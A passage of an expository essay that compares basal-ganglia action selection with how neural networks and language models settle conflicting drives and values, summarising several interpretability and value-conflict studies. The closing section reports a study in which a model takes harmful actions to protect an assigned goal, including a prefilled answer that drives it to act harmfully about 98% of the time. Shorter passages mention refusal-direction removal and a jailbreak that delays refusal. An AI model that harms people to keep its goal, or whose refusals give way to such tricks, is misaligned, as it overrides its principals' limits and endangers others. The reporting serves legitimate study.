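One way to build such a mechanism is to have every competitor inhibit every other, which takes n(n − 1) connections for n competitors. Another is to connect each competitor to and from a central selector, which takes 2n. With 50 competitors, the first design needs 2,450 connections and the second needs 100. Redgrave and colleagues argue that evolution should favour the design with fewer connections for systems spread across the brain, and they propose that the basal ganglia are the selector. They think much selection is also distributed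 through the rest of the brain.

### Removing a constant brake

Signals enter the basal ganglia through the striatum, a large structure beneath the cortex, and the tiny subthalamic nucleus. Both receive excitation from nearly the whole cortex. Signals leave through the output nuclei, which connect to movement centres in the brainstem and to the thalamus, which relays signals back to the cortex.

The neurons of the basal ganglia's output nuclei fire constantly, at about 60 spikes per second in primates (Humphries and Gurney, 2021, *Making decisions in the dark basement of the brain*). They inhibit whatever they connect to, so at rest they suppress movement. When part of the striatum becomes active, it inhibits a particular group of these neurons. Their firing drops, which allows the movement centre they were suppressing to respond to commands from elsewhere in the brain. Through this process,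 called disinhibition, the basal ganglia permit the movement but do not produce it.

The subthalamic nucleus does the opposite. It excites the output nuclei, and does so broadly, which strengthens the brake on many actions at once.

Gurney, Prescott and Redgrave combined these two effects in *A computational model of action selection in the basal ganglia* (2001). Their model, now usually called the GPR model after their initials, divides each structure into channels, one for each action. The striatum and the subthalamic nucleus both receive each channel's salience. The striatum inhibits only that channel's output neurons, while the subthalamic nucleus excites the output neurons of every channel. Because output neurons suppress actions, each channel reduces the suppression of its own action and increases the suppression of all the others.

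### A worked example

A simplified version of the model is

inhibition of action i = 0.2 − sᵢ + 0.5 × (sum of all saliences),

where sᵢ is the salience of action i, 0.2 is the output at rest, and any negative result counts as zero. Suppose an action goes ahead when its inhibition is below 0.15.

| Situation | Salience | Inhibition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any action, at rest | 0 | 0.2 | Held back |
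| Action A, no rival | 0.4 | 0.0 | Goes ahead |
| Action A, with rival B | 0.4 | 0.3 | Held back |
| Rival B | 0.6 | 0.1 | Goes ahead |

A's salience is 0.4 with or without B, but B's arrival raises the inhibition on A from 0.0 to 0.3. So B inhibits A's movement centre rather than only outweighing A. The systems that call for A and B are not directly connected, so a researcher who looked only for a direct connection would miss the inhibition.

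The simplified formula breaks down when more options compete. If a third action has a salience of 0.5, the saliences add up to 1.5, the inhibition on B rises to 0.35, and no action goes ahead. The full model avoids this by including the globus pallidus. The subthalamic nucleus excites the globus pallidus, which inhibits it in return, so the broad excitation rises less as competitors are added. If this loop lowered the factor of 0.5 to one third, the inhibition on B would be 0.1 and the inhibitions on the other two actions would be 0.2 and 0.3, so only B would go ahead. Humphries and Gurney call this capacity scaling.

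A later version of the model adds the loop through the thalamus back to the cortex. Once an action goes ahead, this loop increases its salience, which helps prevent dithering. Suppose action A is under way with a salience of 0.4, the loop adds 0.2, and a new rival appears at 0.45. A's inhibition is 0.125 and the rival's is 0.275, so A continues. Without the loop, the values would be 0.225 and 0.175, and neither action would go ahead.

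### Evidence that the output nuclei act as a brake

If the output nuclei hold actions back, silencing them should make actions hard to suppress. Redgrave and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers injected a drug into a rat's substantia nigra to silence the output nucleus there. The rat then seemed unable to resist turning toward and biting anything that touched its whiskers, and it never got used to repeated touches. When disinhibition instead fails in all channels, animals barely move. Parkinson's disease, which reduces dopamine in the striatum, also makes movements hard to start.

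These results are good evidence for the brake but weaker evidence for selection, because a structure that merely permitted actions chosen elsewhere would produce the same symptoms when damaged. Rats without a cortex provide slightly better evidence for selection. They can still feed, groom and defend themselves, but damage to the relevant parts of the basal ganglia seriously disrupts these behaviours.

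Prescott, Montes González and colleagues (2006), in *A robot model of the basal ganglia*, tested whether the proposed circuit could select actions. They used an extended GPR model to control a small wheeled robot that collected cylinders as if they were food. The robot had five behaviours, such as following a wall and picking up a cylinder. At 84.4% of about 10,000 time steps, the model fully released one behaviour and held back the others. At another 9.7% it released behaviours only partly, and at 5.9% it released none. At 10.1% of the steps, the robot kept to its current behaviour although a rival had a higher salience. The circuit can therefore select actions, but the researchers had tuned the saliences by hand, and success in a robot doesn't show that brains work this way.

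### Partial release

The threshold of 0.15 in the worked example makes release all-or-none, whereas the robot's gate is graded:

gate = 1 − (output of the channel) / 0.169,

with 0.169 as the output at rest and the gate never below zero. If the output falls halfway, the behaviour's motor commands reach the wheels at half strength. The same rule in the worked example, with 0.2 as the resting output, would release B only halfway.

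Prescott and colleagues also ran the model without the robot on 10,000 pairs of saliences. It selected one action cleanly in 78.6% of cases and released actions only partly in 16.7%. Selection was weakest when both saliences were high and nearly equal. But they assumed the graded gate rather than deriving it from neural recordings, so these figures don't show how sharply a real brain selects.

The same circuit can also blend options. In *Integration of navigation and action selection functionalities in a computational model*, Girard, Filliat and colleagues used one copy of it to choose between resting and eating, where mixing the options makes no sense, and another to choose among 36 directions of travel. For travel, the simulated animal combined all the directions whose release from inhibition exceeded a threshold, giving more weight to the less inhibited ones.

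### Two pathways that are active together

The striatum contains two populations of neurons with opposite effects on the output nuclei. The direct pathway inhibits these nuclei, which releases movement. The indirect pathway runs through the globus pallidus and ends up exciting them. In the classic account, the direct pathway means "go" and the indirect pathway "no-go". *Striatal direct and indirect pathways control decision-making behavior* cites experiments consistent with this account, in which stimulating the direct pathway with light increased movement and stimulating the indirect pathway reduced it.

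Cui and colleagues recorded the direct and indirect pathways in animals pressing a key and found them active together, up to 500 milliseconds before the movement. This conflicts with the classic account, which predicts that the indirect pathway should be fairly quiet when an action begins. *Multiple dynamic interactions from basal ganglia direct and indirect pathways* describes one possible explanation, in which the direct pathway selects the desired action while the indirect pathway inhibits its competitors. *The functional logic of corticostriatal connections* argues that both pathways should be active together even for a single action, because individual nerve endings from the cortex contact neurons of both pathways.

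This finding is more of a problem for the go/no-go account than for the GPR model, which sends each channel's salience to both populations. According to *Asymmetric cortical projections to striatal direct and indirect pathways distinctly control actions*, the two populations are active together at the start of a learned sequence, but their activity is largely separate during it. *Segregation of D1 and D2 dopamine receptors* gives the example of mice that learned to press a lever four times. Some direct-pathway neurons stayed active throughout the sequence, while some indirect-pathway neurons were less active than usual. This pattern is harder for the GPR model to explain, because a single salience signal that drives both populations doesn't readily produce it.

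The basal ganglia may also not be what chooses the action. *Computational models of basal-ganglia pathway functions* describes Nambu's hypothesis that the cortex chooses the action and the direct pathway sets when it starts. Trouble starting movements in Parkinson's disease fits both this hypothesis and the GPR model. In *Implementation of a Model of the Cortex Basal Ganglia Loop*, Arakawa (2024) built a similar program, in which a simulated cortex proposes an action and the basal ganglia learn from reward only whether to let it through. Arakawa argues that one human output nucleus may be too coarse to tell actions apart, because it has around 100,000 neurons, while the cortex has around 100 million small columns of neurons. This assumes that the columns represent actions, which Arakawa admits is debatable.

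Humphries and Gurney acknowledge that the GPR model was flawed from the start and say it should be judged by whether it was useful. In research on language models, it is mainly useful for showing what evidence of selection by inhibition would look like.

### Defaults in brains and language models

In the GPR model, no action occurs by default. A language model has no such state, because softmax gives every token a probability and the model always produces one of them. Even declining to answer is an output. The "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku are active by default, and familiar names inhibit them. But nobody has shown that these features inhibit the components that produce an answer, in the way that the basal ganglia's output nuclei inhibit a movement centre.

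Removing the refusal direction looks a little like silencing the output nuclei in a rat, because the model then produces a wide range of answers it normally refuses to give. Showing disinhibition would require evidence that the components behind those answers become more active, but the refusal-direction experiments mostly measured whether the model refused.

### A shared stage that adds

Because every component writes to the residual stream, training can add a component without connecting it separately to each of its rivals, which is also an advantage of a central selector. But in the GPR model, the basal ganglia hold back a losing action's commands before they reach the muscles, whereas a losing component's contribution stays in the residual stream's sum.

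The robot's final step is closer to a language model. It adds up the motor commands of all the behaviours, each multiplied by its gate:

total command = Σᵢ eᵢ · vᵢ,

where eᵢ is the gate for behaviour i and vᵢ its motor command. This has the same form as the sum of bids in the formula for shards, Σᵢ sᵢ(o) · bᵢ(o). The difference is in the weights. A shard's strength sᵢ depends only on what the agent observes, whereas the gate eᵢ also depends on the salience of every rival. Adding up outputs is therefore compatible with inhibition, provided that the inhibition acts on the weights before the sum.

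To look for selection in a language model, researchers would therefore have to test for inhibition directly, by strengthening the components that produce one response and measuring whether the components that produce a competing response write less to the residual stream.

### Persistence and reward

The loop through the thalamus lets an action in progress increase its own salience. A language model has no such loop within a forward pass, and its only feedback comes through the text it has written. In the bomb jailbreak, a half-finished sentence delayed Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusal. This delay resembles the robot's persistence, but the cause is different, because unfinished text can also prolong a refusal.

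The basal ganglia come closest to shard theory in how they learn from reward. In the theory Humphries and Gurney describe, dopamine carries a prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal expected and the reward it got. Dopamine changes the connections from the cortex to the striatum, so an action that led to unexpected reward gains salience in similar situations. Dopamine also has an immediate effect. Redgrave and colleagues conclude that moderately higher levels tend to make it easier to switch between behaviours, and lower levels tend to make it harder.

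Reinforcement plays a smaller part in training a language model. Arakawa's program uses it to train a separate gate, but in a language model it usually adjusts weights throughout the network. An ordinary language model also receives no reward signal while generating a reply, so nothing in it corresponds to dopamine's immediate effect.

### Gates that form in a small transformer

Training a standard transformer can produce something that works like a gate, although nobody designs one into it. In *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations*, Traylor, Merullo and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on a test of working memory, the ability to hold information in mind for a short time. They explain that in the brain, an input gate controls what enters working memory and an output gate controls what the brain reads from it. The basal ganglia and thalamus operate these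 gates on groups of neurons at the front of the cortex.

The task has two memory registers, each holding one symbol. At every step, the transformer receives an instruction ("store" or "ignore"), a register and a symbol, and must output whether the symbol matches the one in that register. "Store" then replaces the register's symbol with the new one, while "ignore" leaves it unchanged. The best simple shortcut the researchers tested got 80% of answers right. Their transformer, with two layers of two attention heads each and no MLPs, got 100%.

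In the first layer, the heads gather the instruction, register and symbol of each step at a single position. In the second layer, heads attend from the current step to the step that last stored a symbol in the same register. Traylor and colleagues found that the keys, which come from the positions a head might read, act as an input gate. Steps marked "store" received 86.8% of the second layer's attention, and steps marked "ignore" received 0.4%. When the researchers changed "store" to "ignore" in a copy of the sequence and patched only the resulting keys into the original run, attention moved away from that step in every case.

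The queries, which come from the current step, act as an output gate. Patching in a query for the other register made the heads attend to the symbol stored there and changed the answer to match. No change to a query made the heads attend to a step marked "ignore".

Traylor and colleagues then trained 20 more transformers with different starting weights. Five reached 100% accuracy, and three of those readily passed both patching tests for gating. The other 15 got between 94% and 99.99% of answers right, but many did badly on the patching tests, with scores as low as 49%. So gating seems to help a transformer reach perfect accuracy, but a transformer can do well without it. The researchers didn't test whether the mechanism still works with more registers or new symbols.

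These gates differ from the basal ganglia in how they exclude information. An ignored symbol stays in the residual stream at its own position with its activity unreduced, but the heads don't read it because its key matches no query. At rest, the output nuclei of the basal ganglia hold back every action, whereas a head can't close every gate at once because its attention weights must add up to one. The most it can do is attend to a position that contributes little.

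The task also tests memory rather than a choice between incompatible actions. The closest parallel in a large model is harm pressure in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the "refuse and redirect" feature keeps attention heads from reading the right answer. As in the small transformers, this works through queries and keys. But the small transformers learned an exact rule from millions of examples of one task, so they don't show that a chat model generally chooses between refusing and answering by opening and closing gates.

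### No known selection nucleus

Redgrave and colleagues propose that the basal ganglia settle many different conflicts in one place. Nobody has identified a part of a language model that does this. The components researchers have found are mostly specific to one kind of conflict. For example, head L10H7 in GPT-2 Small suppresses copied words. The heads that make Llama 3.1 8B favour words from the prompt differ considerably between questions about languages and questions about products. If selection happens in these models, it looks more like the distributed kind that Redgrave and colleagues expect in much of the brain.

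Researchers have not found a selector, but this is only moderate evidence that none exists, because most studies examined a single kind of conflict and could not have revealed a component shared by several. Researchers could look for one by testing one model on several conflicts, such as whether to refuse or comply, whether to answer from memory or from the prompt, and which language to reply in. A shared selector would be a set of components whose removal disrupts the choice in every conflict but leaves the components that promote each option as active as before.

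## Experiments on conflicts between values

Shard theorists ran an early test of their ideas on a network that steers a mouse through mazes, rather than on a language model. The network suits the theory well because it learned entirely from reward and its options are easy to see on a map.

### A mouse that sometimes ignores the cheese

Langosco and colleagues trained the network on 100,000 mazes and rewarded it whenever the mouse reached the cheese. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5 × 5 block of squares at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for what inside the network determines where the mouse goes.

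They began with behaviour in about 5,000 mazes that have a "decision square", where the paths to the cheese and to the corner split. Using three distances, they predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the mouse would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. One of the three was the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. If an agent only wanted its reward sooner, the number of steps would affect its choice but the straight-line distance would not, whereas both would affect a shard that becomes active when cheese looks close. Turner had proposed this test before the project started.

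The evidence for that effect is weak, though. Without the straight-line distance, accuracy fell only to 81.7%. Of 13 networks trained with cheese regions of different sizes, three showed no effect of the distance and one showed the opposite effect.

The team's original post, also called *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, first describes a conflict between a "cheese shard" and a "top-right corner shard", then corrects that description. The researchers had expected those two goals and had dismissed contrary mazes as exceptions. In some mazes the mouse goes to neither place, so they concluded that its goals are richer than those two.

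### Finding the cheese inside the network

Halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels whose activations track the cheese's location. To test these, they replaced the channels' activations with those from another maze. This changed the mouse's most likely move at the decision square in 11% of 200 cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place. The channels therefore carry mostly, but not only, information about the cheese's location.

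Setting a single number in one of these channels to a high value often drew the mouse to the matching spot in the maze. Moving the real cheese worked better, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese. These channels come closer than most components found in language models to tracking an outcome, which is one requirement of the bidding picture.

To weaken the pull of the cheese, the researchers computed

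cheese vector = (activations with cheese) − (activations without cheese),

with the mouse at its starting square both times. They then subtracted this vector at every step through the maze. In 100 mazes, the subtraction made the mouse much less likely to turn toward the cheese. Adding random numbers of similar size just made its movements incoherent.

Adding the cheese vector had almost no effect, however, which is odd if the vector measures how strongly the network seeks cheese. A better explanation is that subtracting the vector hides the cheese, since a network that already detects the cheese gains little from a second signal that it is there. In many mazes the altered network behaved just as it did with no cheese present, although in a few it didn't. The vector from one maze also worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of the same position, whereas a general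 tendency to seek cheese should not depend on where the cheese is.

A reader of the original post asked why the team spoke of motivation when the best-studied channel might only encode a belief about the cheese's location. The reply was that "cheese-seeking motivation" is shorthand for whatever part of the computation draws the mouse to a location that depends on where the cheese is, so changing the belief also changes the motivation. This definition is usable but makes a weak test of shard theory, because a network with one unified ranking of outcomes would also need to represent the cheese's location and would therefore meet the definition too.

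The team also made a "top-right vector" by comparing each maze with a version in which the mouse could reach a higher point in the corner. Adding it drew the mouse to the corner, but subtracting it didn't keep the mouse away. Subtracting the cheese vector while adding the top-right vector produced both effects. Turner reports that combining the vectors this way allows "limited but substantial" mixing of the network's goals.

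This suggests that the vectors change largely separate things. But both changes push the mouse toward the corner and away from the cheese, so combining them is little help in understanding how the network settles a conflict when the pulls toward the cheese and the corner are both strong. The researchers left the interaction between the circuits for later work. The maze results therefore show that one can alter separate inputs to a decision, but they don't establish that the network has separate motivations or test whether one circuit inhibits another.

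### Ten values on a common scale

Researchers have to write requests that put a language model's values in conflict. Che and Wu (2026) wrote 379 of them for *Constitutional Value Potentials*. In one, the user wants to knock down a wasp nest above the front door tonight, which sets helpfulness against harmlessness. The study also includes eight other values: honesty, privacy, autonomy, fairness, wellbeing, non-manipulation, transparency and compliance with the operator's rules. The requests cover 16 of the 45 possible pairs of values.

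In most of the experiments, the model received an instruction about which value to put first, and each request appeared with both orders. Another model, Kimi K2.6, scored every reply from 0 to 100 on how well it preserved each value. The outcome is the difference between the two scores, so it ranges from −100 to 100.

Che and Wu wanted to know whether a conflict between, say, honesty and helpfulness has internal structure in common with one between privacy and autonomy. Their method has three steps:

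1. For each pair of values, find the direction in the model's activations that best predicts the outcome.
2. Find the single axis, or the few axes, that best capture all these directions together.
3. Give each value a "loading", chosen so that the differences between loadings reproduce the pairs' directions along those axes as well as possible.

In symbols,

z = A · h, and margin of value i over value j = (λᵢ − λⱼ) · z,

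where h is the activation after standardising, A holds the shared axes, and λᵢ is the loading of value i. A positive margin predicts that the reply favours value i. With only one axis, z and the loadings are ordinary numbers.

Suppose the data cover two pairs, and the fit puts harmlessness 1.1 above helpfulness and honesty 0.7 above helpfulness. The loadings must add up to zero, so they are 0.5 for harmlessness, 0.1 for honesty and −0.6 for helpfulness. These loadings predict that harmlessness is 0.4 above honesty, a pair the data don't cover.

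| Pair | Difference in loadings | Margin if z = 2 | Margin if z = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness over helpfulness | 1.1 | 2.2 | −1.1 |
| Honesty over helpfulness | 0.7 | 1.4 | −0.7 |
| Harmlessness over honesty (no data) | 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.4 |

The loadings are the same for every request, so all differences between replies come from z. The model should favour harmlessness over helpfulness when z is 2, and helpfulness over harmlessness when z is −1.

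### Predicting conflicts left out of the data

To test the method, Che and Wu left out one pair at a time, built the method's direction from the other pairs and checked how well it predicted which replies broke the priority instruction. They measured this by AUROC, the chance that the readout gives a higher violation score to a randomly chosen reply that broke the instruction than to a randomly chosen reply that followed it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect readout gives 1.

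The readouts' average AUROC ranged from 0.69 to 0.81 across five models (Mistral-7B, Phi-4 and three sizes of Qwen2.5). Che and Wu calculated it separately for each order of priority, so a readout could not score well just by detecting which instruction the model had received. For pairs that include helpfulness or autonomy, these readouts did nearly as well as ones trained on the pair itself. They did worse on pairs of protective values, such as fairness and privacy.

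These figures come from activations averaged over the whole reply, by which time the model has already resolved the conflict, so the readout may detect the outcome rather than how the model reached it. Some of the information is available before the reply begins, though. At the end of the prompt, readouts on the shared axis reached 0.79 to 0.88 in the Qwen models, compared with 0.68 to 0.70 for a classifier given only the text. For this test, Che and Wu used labels from the target pair only to scale and calibrate the readout and to choose the layer. The axis still came from other pairs.

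The readouts also worked on requests with no priority instruction, with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.79 before the reply began. This is some evidence for recurrence across situations, which the bidding picture requires. In Qwen2.5-7B, the axis partly overlaps with the refusal direction, but removing that direction left most of the predictive signal, so the axis is not just the refusal direction.

### One dial or ten bidders?

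Adding a second axis changed the AUROC by at most 0.017. This is slightly hard to reconcile with the bidding picture, in which each value has its own strength that the situation can raise or lower separately. Ten values that varied independently could need up to nine dimensions to describe the differences between them. With one axis, whatever shifts the balance from helpfulness to harmlessness also shifts it from helpfulness to honesty.

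But Che and Wu tried the second axis on only five pairs in two models, and four of those pairs set helpfulness or autonomy against a more protective value. An axis for "do what the user wants" versus "protect someone" would cover most of these conflicts and explain the poor results for conflicts between two protective values. Most of each pair's direction also lies off the shared axis, with cosine similarities of 0.19 to 0.45 for the original ten pairs and 0.01 to 0.18 for the protective pairs added later. A shared axis could therefore miss a lot of value-specific structure.

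Using only the original ten pairs, Che and Wu predicted how honesty and fairness would each stand relative to privacy, and both predictions had the wrong sign. For honesty and privacy, the sign was wrong in 88% of resampled datasets for Qwen2.5-14B and 85% for Mistral. Privacy appeared in only one of the ten pairs, with autonomy, so any error in that pair affected every comparison with privacy. Adding six more pairs helped, but better loadings wouldn't fix the prediction for fairness and privacy in Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral, because that pair's direction had almost no overlap with the axis.

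### Steering the trade-off

Che and Wu also steered Qwen2.5-7B along the directions they had built from other value pairs. At every token, they fixed the activation's component along the direction, then compared replies when it was set strongly toward one value and equally strongly toward the other. Averaged over eight pairs, the outcome shifted 42.8 points toward the intended value, compared with 59.0 points for directions fitted to the target pair itself and 3.2 for random directions.

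The average of 3.2 for random directions exaggerates the contrast. A random direction is as likely to help one value as the other, so large positive and negative swings cancel in the average, and Che and Wu report that single random directions sometimes had large effects. The more convincing result is that the average swing went the intended way for all eight pairs, although it was small for honesty against wellbeing. In a separate experiment, a direction fitted to one pair usually worked on others, with a swing of more than 10 points in 86% of 90 combinations.

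The shift was also gradual. Stronger steering toward the preferred value moved the outcome further but made the replies somewhat less coherent. The gradual shift is consistent with the model weighing considerations against each other, with no single one overriding the rest, at least in the range tested.

These results don't show that each value has its own circuit. The method determines only the differences between loadings, so adding 5 to every loading would not change any prediction. When the margin of honesty over helpfulness rises, honesty might have become stronger or helpfulness weaker. A difference between two logits is ambiguous in the same way. Che and Wu did not look for components specific to one value, or measure whether strengthening one value's components makes another's less active. They say that finding the model's own mechanism would take further causal tests.

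### Values arranged in a circle

Several other studies from 2026 start from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. The theory arranges ten values, such as security, tradition and self-direction, in a circle, where neighbouring values are compatible and opposite values tend to conflict.

*Steering Geometry* (2026) compares steering vectors for different values. These vectors resemble the persona directions researchers use to shift a model's character. Vectors for compatible values had high cosine similarity, while those for conflicting values had low or negative similarity.

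As with overlapping persona features, steering along one value vector automatically changes the activation along the other, so a negative similarity between them can easily be mistaken for suppression. If the security and stimulation vectors each have length 1 and a cosine similarity of −0.5, adding 2 units along the security vector also removes 1 unit along the stimulation vector.

*Value Alignment Tax* (2026) finds traces of the same circle without looking at activations. It measures how values change together across samples when someone steers a model toward one of them, and the values most involved in these joint changes are neighbours on the circle. The paper attributes this to intrinsic properties of how values interact under alignment. That may be right, but a model might also reproduce the circle if it had only learned which values people link or contrast in writing, so neither study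 is strong evidence that the values compete to control behaviour.

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, measured only behaviour. They gave ten models a standard values questionnaire and then 1,440 questions built around 12 conflicts from Schwartz's circle of values. All ten models gave benevolence and tradition higher priority in the concrete conflicts than in the questionnaire, and nine gave power and conformity lower priority. GPT-4o wrote the questions and scored the replies, though its scores agreed with three human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other.

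Assigned roles also changed how the models prioritised conflicting values. For example, a model might have to argue about mass surveillance as a security official or as a civil-rights activist. In 93 of 100 combinations of model and value, the model supported the value most when its role favoured that value, less when it had no role, and least when its role opposed it.

The bidding picture predicts that the strengths of values vary with context, but here a model could produce that variation just by following an instruction to play a part. Zhang and colleagues also found that some values were harder to redirect than others when the question framed them negatively, which they interpret as a possible "bottom line". A value that resists redirection might act as a veto or might just have a very strong bid.

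### A different kind of geometry

Reddy and Liu (*A Geometric Perspective on Stabilizing Value Conflict Resolution*, 2026) studied the weights rather than the activations. They trained a small model, Qwen 3.5 0.8B, on requests that involve value conflicts, and measured how sharply its loss curves upward as the weights move in the most sensitive direction. This curvature was 4,084 for a model trained by reward alone and 1,403 for one that had first learned from example answers. It fell to 1,346 when the examples included written reasoning, and to 1,218 when that reasoning moved in set phases from weighing options to a decision.

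Reddy and Liu take the high first figure as a sign that scalar rewards handle value conflicts badly. But all four models were trained on conflicts, so the difference might come from the training method rather than from conflict. The curvature is also a property of all the weights together, so it doesn't show which parts of the model favour which value, or whether any of them interact.

### An assigned goal against a harm

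The most direct test of whether competing considerations add together used only the model's outputs. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) gave Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct a goal that it could preserve only by doing something harmful. They paired 14 goals with 18 harms, for 252 conflicts. For each conflict, they took the logit of the harmful answer and subtracted the logit of the answer that gave up the goal.

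Separately, they had the model compare goals with goals and harms with harms, and used its answers to place each goal on a scale of importance and each harm on a scale of severity. These comparisons never paired a goal with a harm. They then tested the formula

margin for harm ≈ α + β_G · (importance of the goal) − β_H · (severity of the harm).

For example, if α is 0 and both weights are 2, a goal one unit above average and a harm 1.5 units above average give a margin of 2 − 3 = −1. The model would then choose the harm 27% of the time. The table shows how much of the variation in margins each version of the formula explained on conflicts that were not used to fit it.

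| What the formula includes | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Importance of the goal only | 23.4% |
| Severity of the harm only | 30.2% |
| Both, added | 55.8% |
| Both, plus an interaction between them | 59.2% |
| A separate effect fitted for each goal and each harm, added | 81.0% |
| The same, plus an interaction | 88.8% |

The effects are mostly additive, and interactions contribute a little. This result fits the sum in the bidding picture better than a fixed rule such as "never do anything severely harmful", which would make the goal irrelevant beyond some level of harm. The result comes from one model, and the prompt supplied the goals, so the model might not pursue them on its own.

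Unfortunately, an additive result can't rule inhibition in or out. Suppose a goal pushes toward the harmful action with strength G, caution pushes against it with strength H, and the goal's components also reduce the activity of caution by half of G. The margin is then

G − (H − 0.5 · G) = 1.5 · G − H,

which is still a sum of one term for the goal and one for the harm. Only if the goal switched caution off completely would the formula start to fail. The logits alone therefore can't distinguish inhibition from a goal that simply has a larger weight.

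Jaipersaud and Creager also found that a single word can largely determine what a model does. They inserted one of the two answers into the conversation as if the model had chosen it, then asked the model to act by calling a software tool. The model took the harmful action about 98% of the time after the harmful answer and about 3% of the time after the refusal. Once the answer was in the text, any opposing tendency had almost no effect. This looks like one side suppressing the other, but the effect may come only from the answer being in the text.

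The model's choices also depended on the setting and the form of the reply. When the researchers embedded 94 of the conflicts in fictional scenarios, the margins shifted toward refusal by a roughly constant amount and kept much of their order (rank correlation 0.69). The model chose the harmful action in 47.8% of replies when it described its next step in a sentence, and in 73.8% when it had to call a tool. In a simulated mailbox where it had to discover the conflict by reading messages, the rate was 2.8%. But 84% of those runs ended without the model resolving the conflict either way, so the low rate is not a sign of strong caution.
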